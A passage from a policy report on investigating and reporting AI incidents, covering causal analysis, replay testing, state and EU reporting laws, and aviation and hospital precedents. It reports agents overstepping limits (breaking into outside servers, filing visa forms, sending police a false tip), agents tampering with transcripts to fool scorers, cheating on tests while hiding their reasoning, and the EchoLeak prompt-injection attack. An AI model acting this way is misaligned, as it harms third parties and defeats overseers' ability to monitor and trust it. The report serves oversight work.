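| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
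| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the record of where the woman had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had built in the one-second delay to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms. By the end of the delay, the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, and the system was not designed to brake hard in that situation just to reduce the impact. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

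The records also contradicted the operator's account. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been attending to a tablet on the console, which displayed the route and let her flag unusual events. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that time, and a camera inside the car showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds. Records from a streaming company showed that a television programme was playing on her phone throughout the drive.

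Investigators needed simulations to find out what would have prevented the crash. Uber's system disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated what its braking would have done, with 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and angle. The simulated car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result.

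NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes another test, in which Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The newer software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking no more than about half a second later. But Uber conducted the test itself. It had also changed several parts of the software since March, so the result doesn't show which change would have saved the pedestrian.

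Investigators could not tell from the car's data why an inattentive operator was alone in the car, so they relied on interviews and company documents. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one the previous autumn. It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. Managers could watch videos from inside the cars but seldom did, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked this operator's videos.

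The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. Sensors don't record safety culture, so the investigators inferred that it was inadequate from what the company had failed to set up.

### Fault trees

A fault tree can show how the crash's several causes combined. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) explains that the analyst starts with the unwanted event and works backwards to the events that were necessary and sufficient for it. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* describes the two main ways of joining these events: an AND gate, where the event above occurs only if all the events below it do, and an OR gate, where any one of them is enough.

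A simplified tree for Tempe would put three events under an AND gate: Uber's software did not brake in time, Volvo's automatic braking was turned off, and the operator was not watching the road. The simulations, and the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react, suggest that removing any one of these events would have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. Uber, Volvo and the operator could each correctly say that the crash depended on the other two events.

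At the bank, unsuitable advice reaches a customer only if the assistant produces it and the output filter misses it. The assistant might produce it because its training data contained old advice, its product list was out of date, or it misread the customer's income. Each of these causes, paired with the filter's failure, forms a minimal cut set, which is a smallest combination of events that is enough to cause the harm. Because the filter's failure is in all three pairs, the bank can make them all less likely by improving the filter before it knows which one occurred.

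When data is unavailable, the analyst leaves a branch open and marks it as an "undeveloped event", so readers can see which missing record matters. The method is less suited to harms that occur even when every part works as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies an alternative, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, which is meant to fill gaps left by root-cause analysis and similar methods. Analysts using it examine how people and machines control each other, and look for instructions that would be unsafe even if nothing had broken.

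### Finding the causes of an agent's failure

An investigator drawing a fault tree for an AI agent needs some idea of which causes to include. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular task, the tools available and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. The paper uses "cognitive" to classify observable behaviour and does not assume that agents think as people do.

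| Group | Possible explanation at the bank | Records that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Old transcripts taught the assistant to recommend a withdrawn product | Training data, change logs, standing instructions, scaffolding logs |
| Contextual factor | The product database was unavailable, so the assistant guessed | Customer's messages, database responses and errors, tool versions |
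| Cognitive error | The assistant took a yearly income for a monthly one | Written reasoning, answers and actions |

A cognitive error is closest to the harm, but it arises from causes in the other two groups. The assistant might have misread the income because the form didn't specify a period, an omission the bank could fix in an afternoon. The agent's written reasoning, answers and actions can help an investigator with all three groups, but for cognitive errors the investigator has little other evidence.

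Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could email hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The public accounts don't show whether Copilot treated the hidden text as a request from the user or identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. These two faults would probably need different fixes. To tell which occurred, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and Copilot's reasoning, none of which Microsoft included in its public notice.

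The framework has no separate group for management decisions. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model has four levels, and two of them cover organisational influences and supervision. An investigator who used only the framework's three groups could describe the fault in Uber's software in detail without asking who had removed the second operator.

Agents that work over long periods or with other agents need further records. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, asked what a report should contain when someone has attacked an agent. Two editors compared agents with other AI systems and combined the views of 23 experts from universities and industry. They concluded that existing reporting schemes do not adequately cover what makes agents different, and listed what to add:

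- everything the agent read from and wrote to its memory;
- the chain of delegation, from the person or agent that began the task, and the identity used for each action;
- the independence and tools the agent was allowed, and those it actually used;
- which other agents took part and every message between them.

The difference between permitted and actual independence could matter at the bank. If the rules required an adviser to approve each recommendation but the software let the assistant send them directly, a report that described only the rules would omit the cause. The list combines expert opinions, and Pustozerova and colleagues did not test whether investigators with all this information would reach better conclusions.

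Public accounts contain little of the information needed to show what caused a harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of agent failures, attacks and demonstrated flaws. For 390 of them, the sources did not establish whether safeguards had worked. None of the records had sources with enough information to classify the agent's access to tools, and the AI's role was debatable in 113. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, but these gaps do not make the danger look greater.

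Outsiders therefore often have to guess. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) used expert knowledge to infer likely technical causes for cases in the AI Incident Database. *Root cause analysis of AI safety incidents* (Mylius) proposed using language models to suggest causes from incident reports. Such guesses help an investigator decide which records to request, but a guess based on a news article adds no evidence to the article, however confident the guess is. The European Commission's draft reporting form allows for this uncertainty. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it asks at first only for the likely cause and leaves the root cause to the final report.

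### Replaying the case with one thing changed

An investigator who has the records can test a suspected cause by replaying the recorded case with one thing changed. The bank would give both version 6 and version 7 the customer's original messages, the same standing instructions and the same product data. It would have to run each version many times, because a language model can answer differently each time.

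Suppose version 7 gives the harmful advice in 8 of 200 replays and version 6 gives it in 2 of 200. The rates are 0.04 and 0.01. The excess share is:

(0.04 - 0.01) / 0.04 = 0.75

Comparing how often the old and new versions give harmful advice provides an estimate of the probability of necessity. This is the chance that the harm would not have happened without the new version, given that the new version was running and the harm did happen. In 1,000 conversations like the one that led to the harm, version 7 would give harmful advice about 40 times and version 6 about 10 times. If those 10 conversations would have gone wrong under either version, the other 30 of the 40 would not have gone wrong without version 7, so the estimate is 30 out of 40, or 0.75.

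The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- Nothing except the version differs between the two sets of replays.
- The replays recreate the original conditions closely enough for the rates to apply to the real conversation.
- The people who judge the answers apply the same standard to both versions, preferably without knowing which version wrote which answer.
- Version 7 never prevents harmful advice that version 6 would have given.

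If only the last assumption fails, the true figure is at least 0.75. Version 7 would then avoid some of version 6's 10 failures, so fewer than 10 of version 7's 40 failures would have happened with version 6 too. If any other assumption fails, the true figure could be higher or lower than 0.75.

Two hundred replays are also too few. If the versions were equally likely to give the harmful advice, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur by chance about one time in ten. Two more harmful answers from version 6 would have reduced the estimate from 0.75 to 0.5. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from zero to about 0.95, so the test hardly narrows the answer. With 2,000 replays of each version and the same rates, the interval would be about 0.59 to 0.85. American civil courts generally ask whether something was more likely than not the cause, and only the larger test would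 support answering yes with confidence.

Even a precise score of 0.75 does not mean that version 7 deserves three quarters of the blame. Suppose the harm required both the new version and a faulty product list. Replacing either one might prevent most of the failures, so each could score 0.75, for a total of 1.5. If either fault was enough on its own, correcting just one would make little difference, so both could score close to zero even though together they caused the harm. An investigator therefore has to change suspected causes together as well as separately.

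In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have contributed to the problem when combined. Replaying conversations with the old and new models could show that the update mattered. To find out which changes were responsible, OpenAI would have to build and test models with different combinations of them, and nobody outside the company could do that.

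### When replay fails

Because outputs are random, rare harms take many replays to study. If the harmful answer appears once in 10,000 replays, the bank would need 80,000 to see it eight times on average. Recording the settings and the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, helps to recreate a particular answer. But to claim that one customer would have been safe under version 6, the bank must still assume that chance would have worked in a comparable way under both versions, and nobody can check that for a single conversation.

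The model may also no longer be available. If the hospital's vendor has retired the version that drafted a doctor's notes, investigators who replay the case on its successor are testing a different system. Ezell and colleagues want developers to give investigators secure access to the original version in its original software environment when an incident is serious enough. Vendors would then have to keep old models in working order, which their customers cannot do for them.

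Missing context causes similar problems. Web pages change, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the text an attacker used to manipulate an agent may exist only briefly while the agent is running. Some business customers also have agreements under which the developer stores none of their prompts or the model's answers. An investigator who fills the gap with a plausible prompt learns how the model responds to that prompt, which may not be the one that led to the harm.

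Incidents are also harder to replay when the agent takes actions. A replay can't send a real payment twice, so the investigator feeds the agent the recorded responses from its tools. If the agent does something it didn't do the first time, the recording contains no response to that action, and someone has to invent one. The further the replay departs from the original, the more it depends on the investigator's assumptions. Volvo faced a simple version of this problem and assumed that the woman would keep walking in a straight line at a constant speed.

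In July 2026, OpenAI's agents shared a message board. An investigator could replay one agent with the other agents' messages held fixed, but the others would have reacted to anything it did differently. Removing the agent that first posted a useful discovery might have changed little, because another agent could have made the same discovery soon after. Pustozerova and colleagues note that harm can emerge from the interaction of components that each perform as expected. In such a case, an investigator would have to rerun the whole group many times, and might still find no single agent whose removal would have prevented the attack.

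Some harms are visible only across many users. In a hypothetical example, follow-ups on abnormal results were late after 60 of 1,000 hospital visits in which the doctor used the AI assistant and 40 of 1,000 in which the doctor did not. Every draft the assistant wrote might look acceptable on its own. If the two groups of visits were otherwise alike, the assistant accounted for about 20 of the 60 delays, but nobody could say which 20 patients would have had a timely follow-up without it. The groups may well differ, since busy doctors might be more likely both to use the assistant and to overlook a test result.

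Comparing harm rates by level of autonomy in Kumar and colleagues' registry is misleading because the cases came to light in different ways. Among 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 8 percent of those involving simple assistants and 54 percent of those involving fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 records about assistants came from researchers who had reported or demonstrated a flaw, usually before it hurt anyone, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full set of 487 records for how each case had come to light, the figures were 42 percent for assistants and 45 percent for fully autonomous agents. The registry does not count agents that worked without trouble, so it cannot show how much autonomy adds to the risk.

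### An agent's own account of its reasons

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this text sometimes reveals a plan. Ezell and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that an OpenAI agent had written about skipping the checks on its code before it cheated on a programming test in that way. Baker and colleagues also found that penalising models for such thoughts in training could lead them to hide the thoughts and continue the behaviour. An investigator therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model before deciding how much weight to give its written reasoning.

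A model's written reasoning can be misleading even if nobody has trained the model to hide anything. Ezell and colleagues note that this reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. If a model writes a plan to cheat and then cheats, the plan is fairly strong evidence of what caused the action, because the model went on to do what it had written. A harmless explanation is weaker evidence, since the model might have written the same words whatever had led to its action.

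Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning in the July 2026 incident that the agents mainly wanted to fool the scoring program, not to steal the test answers. The agents' conduct supports this reading, because they continued the attack after finding a way to generate the answers themselves. But some agents had tampered with their transcripts, so the explanation needs checking.

The agents' stated reason for not using the answers was that the scoring program would read their transcripts. OpenAI could check this by rerunning the test in an environment the agents could not escape and truthfully telling half of them that the program did not read transcripts. If those agents submitted the answers while the others looked for the scoring code, the stated reason would be much more credible. If both groups behaved alike, investigators should doubt it, however often it appears in the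 transcripts.

### From a cause to a responsible person

Suppose a larger test confirms that version 7 was probably necessary for the unsuitable advice. The bank's trail shows that 9 of 200 test answers were unsuitable on 3 March and that the head of lending waived a retest on 5 March. The waiver made a difference only if the retest would have gone badly and the bank would then have held the version back.

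The bank can check the first condition by running the retest now, if it still has version 7. A replay can't settle the second condition, because it concerns what managers would have done with a launch date approaching. They already knew about 9 unsuitable answers and went ahead, so another bad result might not have stopped them. The NTSB had the same difficulty when it investigated Uber. It could find that removing the second operator had taken away a safeguard, but it could not test whether the driver would have put her phone away with a colleague beside her.

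The head of lending may be responsible even if the waiver changed nothing. Someone whose job is to protect customers, and who knows that 9 of 200 answers were unsuitable, has a duty to find out why before releasing the product. An investigator judging whether that duty was met needs to know what the head of lending had read by 5 March, what the bank's rules required and whether anyone had objected. An audit trail may contain all of this, but the standard of care has to come from the bank's rules, a regulator or a court.

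## Whether reporting rules catch the incidents that matter, and in time

A regulator can apply such a standard only to incidents it hears about. Laws that require developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents are new, and in July 2025 Wei and Heim found them only in China and the EU. The events of 2026 gave the EU's and California's rules their first serious test.

### Whether the law covered the July break-in

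California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already explained in July how the law could miss such an incident, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require physical injury or catastrophic damage, and nobody was hurt in the break-in. The fourth, which concerns a model that deceives its developer, applies only if several conditions all hold.

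For the incident to qualify, the agents must have used deception to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to finish a task. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The incident probably meets that condition, because ExploitGym measures hacking in a closed environment and OpenAI did not plan an attack on a real company. Finally, the deception must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest condition to show, because the intrusion injured no one and did limited financial harm.

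Evidence published in August makes it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive. METR and Redwood Research found that some agents had tampered with their own transcripts and that the agents were mainly trying to fool the scoring program. The link to catastrophic risk is still doubtful. The agents broke into a company without being told to, but breaching 41 servers falls far short of the law's threshold of $1 billion in damage.

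SB 53 also makes the developer decide by itself whether its agents deceived it before it has to report to the state, and lets it stay silent if it decides they didn't. This order is wrong because deciding takes an investigation like METR and Redwood Research's, which the report is supposed to prompt. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. They would also consider requiring reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, or expose failures of safety and security.

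Even a mandatory report would have revealed little. In July, Arnold and Llerena wanted to know whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents beforehand. It had, on 27 June, but California's reporting form has no question about earlier incidents.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now says California should have kept to his original bill, which the governor vetoed. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

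The EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm but not deception, and DLA Piper (2025) points out that the AI Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. In the July incident, nobody died and no critical infrastructure stopped working. The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private software, which a lawyer could call either serious harm to property or just expensive work for the company's engineers. If the customer records they read included Europeans' personal data, someone could also argue that the incident breached data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right.

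Fischer and Presta conclude that the Act arguably did not cover the attack. They cite Herbosch (2026), *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article written with Hannes Bastians for the legal publication Lawfare. But according to that article's summary, the incident was reportable, though future ones may not be.

A future incident could fall outside the Act if the model involved is still a research prototype. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI ran two models in July, a research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it now sells. The exclusion fits the prototype much better. If the prototype had attacked Hugging Face without GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report the attack.

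A company that is unsure can report anyway, and the European Commission has said that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. The office found that the information OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents was insufficient, and asked both companies about security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Commission was still questioning them in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

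A Commission spokesperson confirmed to the news site Euractiv that OpenAI did not formally report a more recently discovered security incident, known as RubyGems. The spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

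### Three clocks

A broader definition would not help with an incident that nobody has noticed. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four kinds of unwanted behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee;
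- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool.

Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. It had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), one model filed 20 visa applications on a live State Department website, one in May and 19 in August, and Anthropic told US officials in early October. If someone had caught the May application within a few weeks, Anthropic could have prevented the other 19.

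In the other case, at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to recall "someone matching the description" in the area. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The police department's system treated the tip as spam, so homicide investigators never received it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published its report two days later.

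The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Hoefer notes that a case like this involves at least three separate delays, which need different remedies.

| Clock | Example from 2026 | What existing deadlines do |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | False tip: 72 days | Nothing, because they start later |
| Detection to notice | False tip: 9 days; Australia's Medicare portal: about a month | Limit the delay if the incident qualifies |
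| Notice to publication | False tip: 2 days | Nothing, because the laws require no prompt publication |

A 72-hour deadline would have saved six days in Philadelphia and several weeks in Australia, if the law had covered either incident.

Keeping records does not ensure early detection. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and found evidence of a fourth intrusion that had been on record since January.

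Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four intrusions and nothing else as severe. The false tip became known 19 days after Anthropic published that result. The two findings are consistent, because Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe. But even a very large search mainly finds the kind of incident it was set up to find.

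A reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to search for incidents. Suppose two developers each have 20 reportable incidents in a year. The first monitors its models carefully, finds 16 and reports them all on time. The second hardly looks, finds four and reports those on time. Both have obeyed the law, and neither would be fined for late reporting. But the first has paid for the monitoring, prepared four times as many reports, and looks four times as dangerous to anyone who compares the totals.

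New York's rule is a little stricter, because the reporting period starts once the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred, but a developer that learns nothing still has no deadline. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital is treated as having discovered a data breach on the first day that reasonable diligence would have revealed it. A similar rule for AI would make it risky for developers not to look for incidents, though regulators would have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable. They could at least require every report to give the dates of both the event and its discovery, so that long delays are visible.

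Monitoring also needs people. In a study of cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3 percent of incidents. That figure may not apply to developers' own tests, because a commercial service has customers who complain when it fails. Nobody outside Anthropic was likely to notice a strange line in a test transcript, and the police who received the tip had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written it.

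### Who falls outside the rules

Laws aimed at frontier developers are based on the assumption that danger rises with the computing power used to train a model. Matias and Zhang argue that training compute is a poor guide to the risk from agents, and would judge that risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it has. The false tip supports their view, because it involved a model from Haiku, Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, and the harm depended on the model's access to a live police website.

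A rule that applies only to developers will produce few reports about openly available models, because a developer usually can't see what its model does once people have downloaded it. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the developer to the organisation that deploys the system. The bank with the mortgage assistant would then report bad advice itself. The state laws do not require that, and the EU's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

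Wider reporting duties would bring new problems. A deployer often has no access to the model's records, so it may be unable to say what went wrong. Matias and Zhang warn that there are no standards for AI incidents, so reports from thousands of deployers might not be comparable. A sensible start would be a short common form that the deployer sends to both the government and the developer. The developer could then add what it knows.

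The organisations that agents attack have few rights to information. The state laws require developers to report incidents to a government office, but not to tell the victim. Data breach laws do require notifying the people affected, but Fischer and Presta point out that most of the reported attacks by agents exposed no personal data. The US agencies' guidance recommends coordinating with affected parties, but it is voluntary. Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

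A fast warning can help a victim more than a detailed one. Hugging Face revoked its stolen credentials without knowing whose agents had taken them, but a company that hadn't noticed the theft would need someone to tell it. A duty to warn the victim within hours could be much simpler than a duty to report to government, because the developer would only have to give the time, the system affected and the name of someone to call.

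### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI observed that the public had learned about recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting. Its policy brief made seven recommendations. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the July incident and the breach in Australia.

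| Recommendation | What might have been different |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI would have had to report that agents had taken over its package store |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Nobody would doubt whether the EU's rules applied to the prototype |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR and Redwood Research would not have needed OpenAI's invitation |
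| Make it easier to attribute an agent's actions | Hugging Face might have known whose agents they were before 20 July |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Investigators might have had more than one transcript from before 6 July |
| Pilot safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports | OpenAI might have told Australia before it finished its own inquiry |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Someone outside OpenAI could have checked the repairs |

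Reporting near misses offers the best chance of a timely warning. OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June that agents were using the package store to get into other parts of the network. If that had been reportable within 72 hours, a government would have heard by 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 12 July, a day after they entered. An official who received the earlier report would still have had to recognise the danger and persuade OpenAI to pause.

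The strongest objection to including near misses is that there are so many of them. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and any of those attempts might have led to something worse. Suppose developers send a state 10,000 notices a year, of which 10 deserve an investigation. If officials recognise nine of the 10 but also wrongly pick out 2 percent of the rest, they will pursue about 200 false leads, and only one in 23 of their investigations will be warranted. A small office could miss a serious incident that it would have handled well if that had been the only notice it received that week.

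Supporters can reply by proposing tiers of reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law can cover a wide range of events when reports take little work, and that the narrow categories in today's laws would suit more demanding disclosures. They would also accept periodic reports for many events, and would let a company send a brief notice first and a full account after it has dealt with the incident. Developers might therefore send quarterly counts of routine cheating, a short notice when an agent takes control of an internal system, and an immediate warning when one reaches someone outside the company.

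Suppose this sorting leaves 200 notices that need individual attention, including all 10 serious ones. With the same error rates, officials would pick out about 13 cases, few enough for a small office to manage, and nine of them would deserve an investigation.

Tiered reporting works only if companies put events in the right tier, and they have a reason to call a serious event routine. The tiers should therefore depend mainly on facts that an inspector can check later, such as whether an agent reached a system it had no permission to use, and much less on the company's own opinion of how dangerous the event was. Officials would also need to inspect a random sample of the events behind the quarterly counts.

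The regular summaries that large frontier developers already send to California's Office of Emergency Services would be a suitable place for the counts. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that how to sort incident information is one of the choices that will shape the state's management of AI risks for years.

### California's first annual summary

The Office of Emergency Services is due to send the legislature its first annual summary on 1 January 2027. Under State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the summary covers the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed since the preceding report, so the first one should cover the law's first year. It will include reports from the public as well as from developers, according to CalMatters.

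The summary could show whether developers have reported anything the office considers a critical safety incident, and perhaps what kinds of failure were involved. Even that would be new information. Shortly before the law took effect, CalMatters cited a Stanford group's finding that only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents.

The summary won't name companies or models, and it probably won't say much about the best-known events of 2026. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no breakout so far had clearly met the definition in the state laws. The summary might therefore include very few incidents or none, and readers could easily take that as good news.

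Suppose ten qualifying incidents occurred in 2026. If developers had a 50 percent chance of noticing each one and a 30 percent chance of deciding that a noticed incident was reportable, each incident would have a 15 percent chance of being reported to the state. The chance that none would be reported is 0.85^10, or about 20 percent, so an empty summary would be weak evidence that nothing serious had happened.

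The number of reports will also be a poor measure of whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because it will rise if companies monitor their models better. The office could make the summary more useful by including how many reports it judged below the threshold, how many came from the public, and how long each incident went unnoticed. It could publish these figures without identifying any company.

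## Whether candid reporting survives the threat of punishment

California's summary will leave out the names of companies, which spares the companies embarrassment but does not protect them in court. A frank account of a failure covers what went wrong, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. As Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor wants the same information.

On 3 March, 9 of 200 test answers were unsuitable, and on 5 March the head of lending waived the retest. Suppose the bank's rules required that retest, and two weeks later the mortgage assistant gave a customer bad advice. The engineer who ran the test now has to write an account for other banks that use the same model. It would help them most to know that she warned the head of lending about the 9 answers, agreed to call them "minor" in her summary, and watched the release go ahead. If she admits this, she could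 lose her job and the customer could win their lawsuit. She could instead write that the bank had found and resolved a quality issue, which would be safe for her but useless to the other banks.

The bank's lawyer has a duty to the bank but not to its competitors. If a full written account would save the bank $400,000 by preventing repeats but add $500,000 to what it expects to pay in legal claims, the lawyer should advise against writing it. If nine other banks could each save $100,000 by reading it, the account would prevent $1.3 million of losses in total, but the bank that wrote it would still be $100,000 worse off. A law that kept the account out of court would solve the bank's problem, partly at the expense of customers with good claims.

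### Danish aviation before and after protection

In 1997, Denmark's aviation regulator had to reveal the contents of incident reports under freedom of information law. By 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the regulator's directors (Christensen, 2007).

In 2001 the Danish parliament required pilots, air traffic controllers and other licence holders to report certain events, and allowed the state to fine them for staying silent. In return, nobody could prosecute or discipline them on the basis of a report they filed within 72 hours, and revealing a reporter's identity became an offence. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) lists exceptions, including accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only if he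 reports it too, so neither gains by waiting to see whether the other reports.

Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year of non-punitive reporting, up from 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international aviation safety group. Most of the increase came from kinds of events that controllers had not reported before. A fairer comparison is reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow, which roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Reports of flight operations rose by more than 75 percent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

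The duty, the confidentiality and the immunity began together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The air traffic company also set up an investigation department and began telling controllers what resulted from their reports. The earlier fall in reports is better evidence for confidentiality, because no new duty began then, though Christensen does not rule out other causes. Moxon, writing for FlightGlobal, described a similar fall in the Netherlands. Prosecutors took three Amsterdam controllers to court over a 1998 incident in which an airliner had to abandon its take-off because another was crossing the runway. The court found fault but imposed no punishment, but the European agency Eurocontrol still blamed the case for a 50 percent drop in reports.

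The Danish reports also seem to have made flying safer. They revealed many cases of aircraft straying onto runways, mainly private planes at one airport with a complicated layout. After a safety campaign in 2002, recorded cases among private pilots fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. Reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year, so pilots had not stopped reporting.

Denmark had more than 6,000 aviation licences, so its regulator could publish lessons without exposing anyone, which would not be possible with ten frontier AI developers. Denmark's law also protected individuals, who could not redesign the airport or hire more controllers. It is therefore a better model for protecting an engineer at OpenAI than for protecting the company.

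### Hospitals

Under a 2005 US law, hospitals can send accounts of patient harm to patient safety organisations, and courts generally cannot use those accounts. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) concluded in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) that the programme had fallen short in helping hospitals learn from each other nationally.

Many hospitals don't notice the harm. The inspector general reviewed 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and later asked hospitals about 266 harmful events among them. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that hospitals' own systems had missed 49 percent of these events, and that it was unclear whether they had captured another 16 percent. An earlier inspection, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, had found that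 hospitals captured only 14 percent of harmful events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals also often failed to pass on the events they captured. They had a duty to report 15 of these events to an outside authority and a protected channel for doing so, but they reported only five. Fifteen events is a small sample.

A duty to report can also fail when hospitals recognise harm. *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals* examined Canadian hospital records from 2018 to 2021, during which reporting became compulsory. The researchers found no evidence that staff had reported any of 302 serious events, before or after the change, although they learned of 76 others that staff had reported.

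Denmark again did better by combining a duty to report with protection from punishment. According to *Increasing the options for reducing adverse events*, doctors wrote half of the reports from Danish hospitals, compared with at most 10 percent at the best Australian sites. The two health systems differ in many other ways, so the law may explain only part of the gap.

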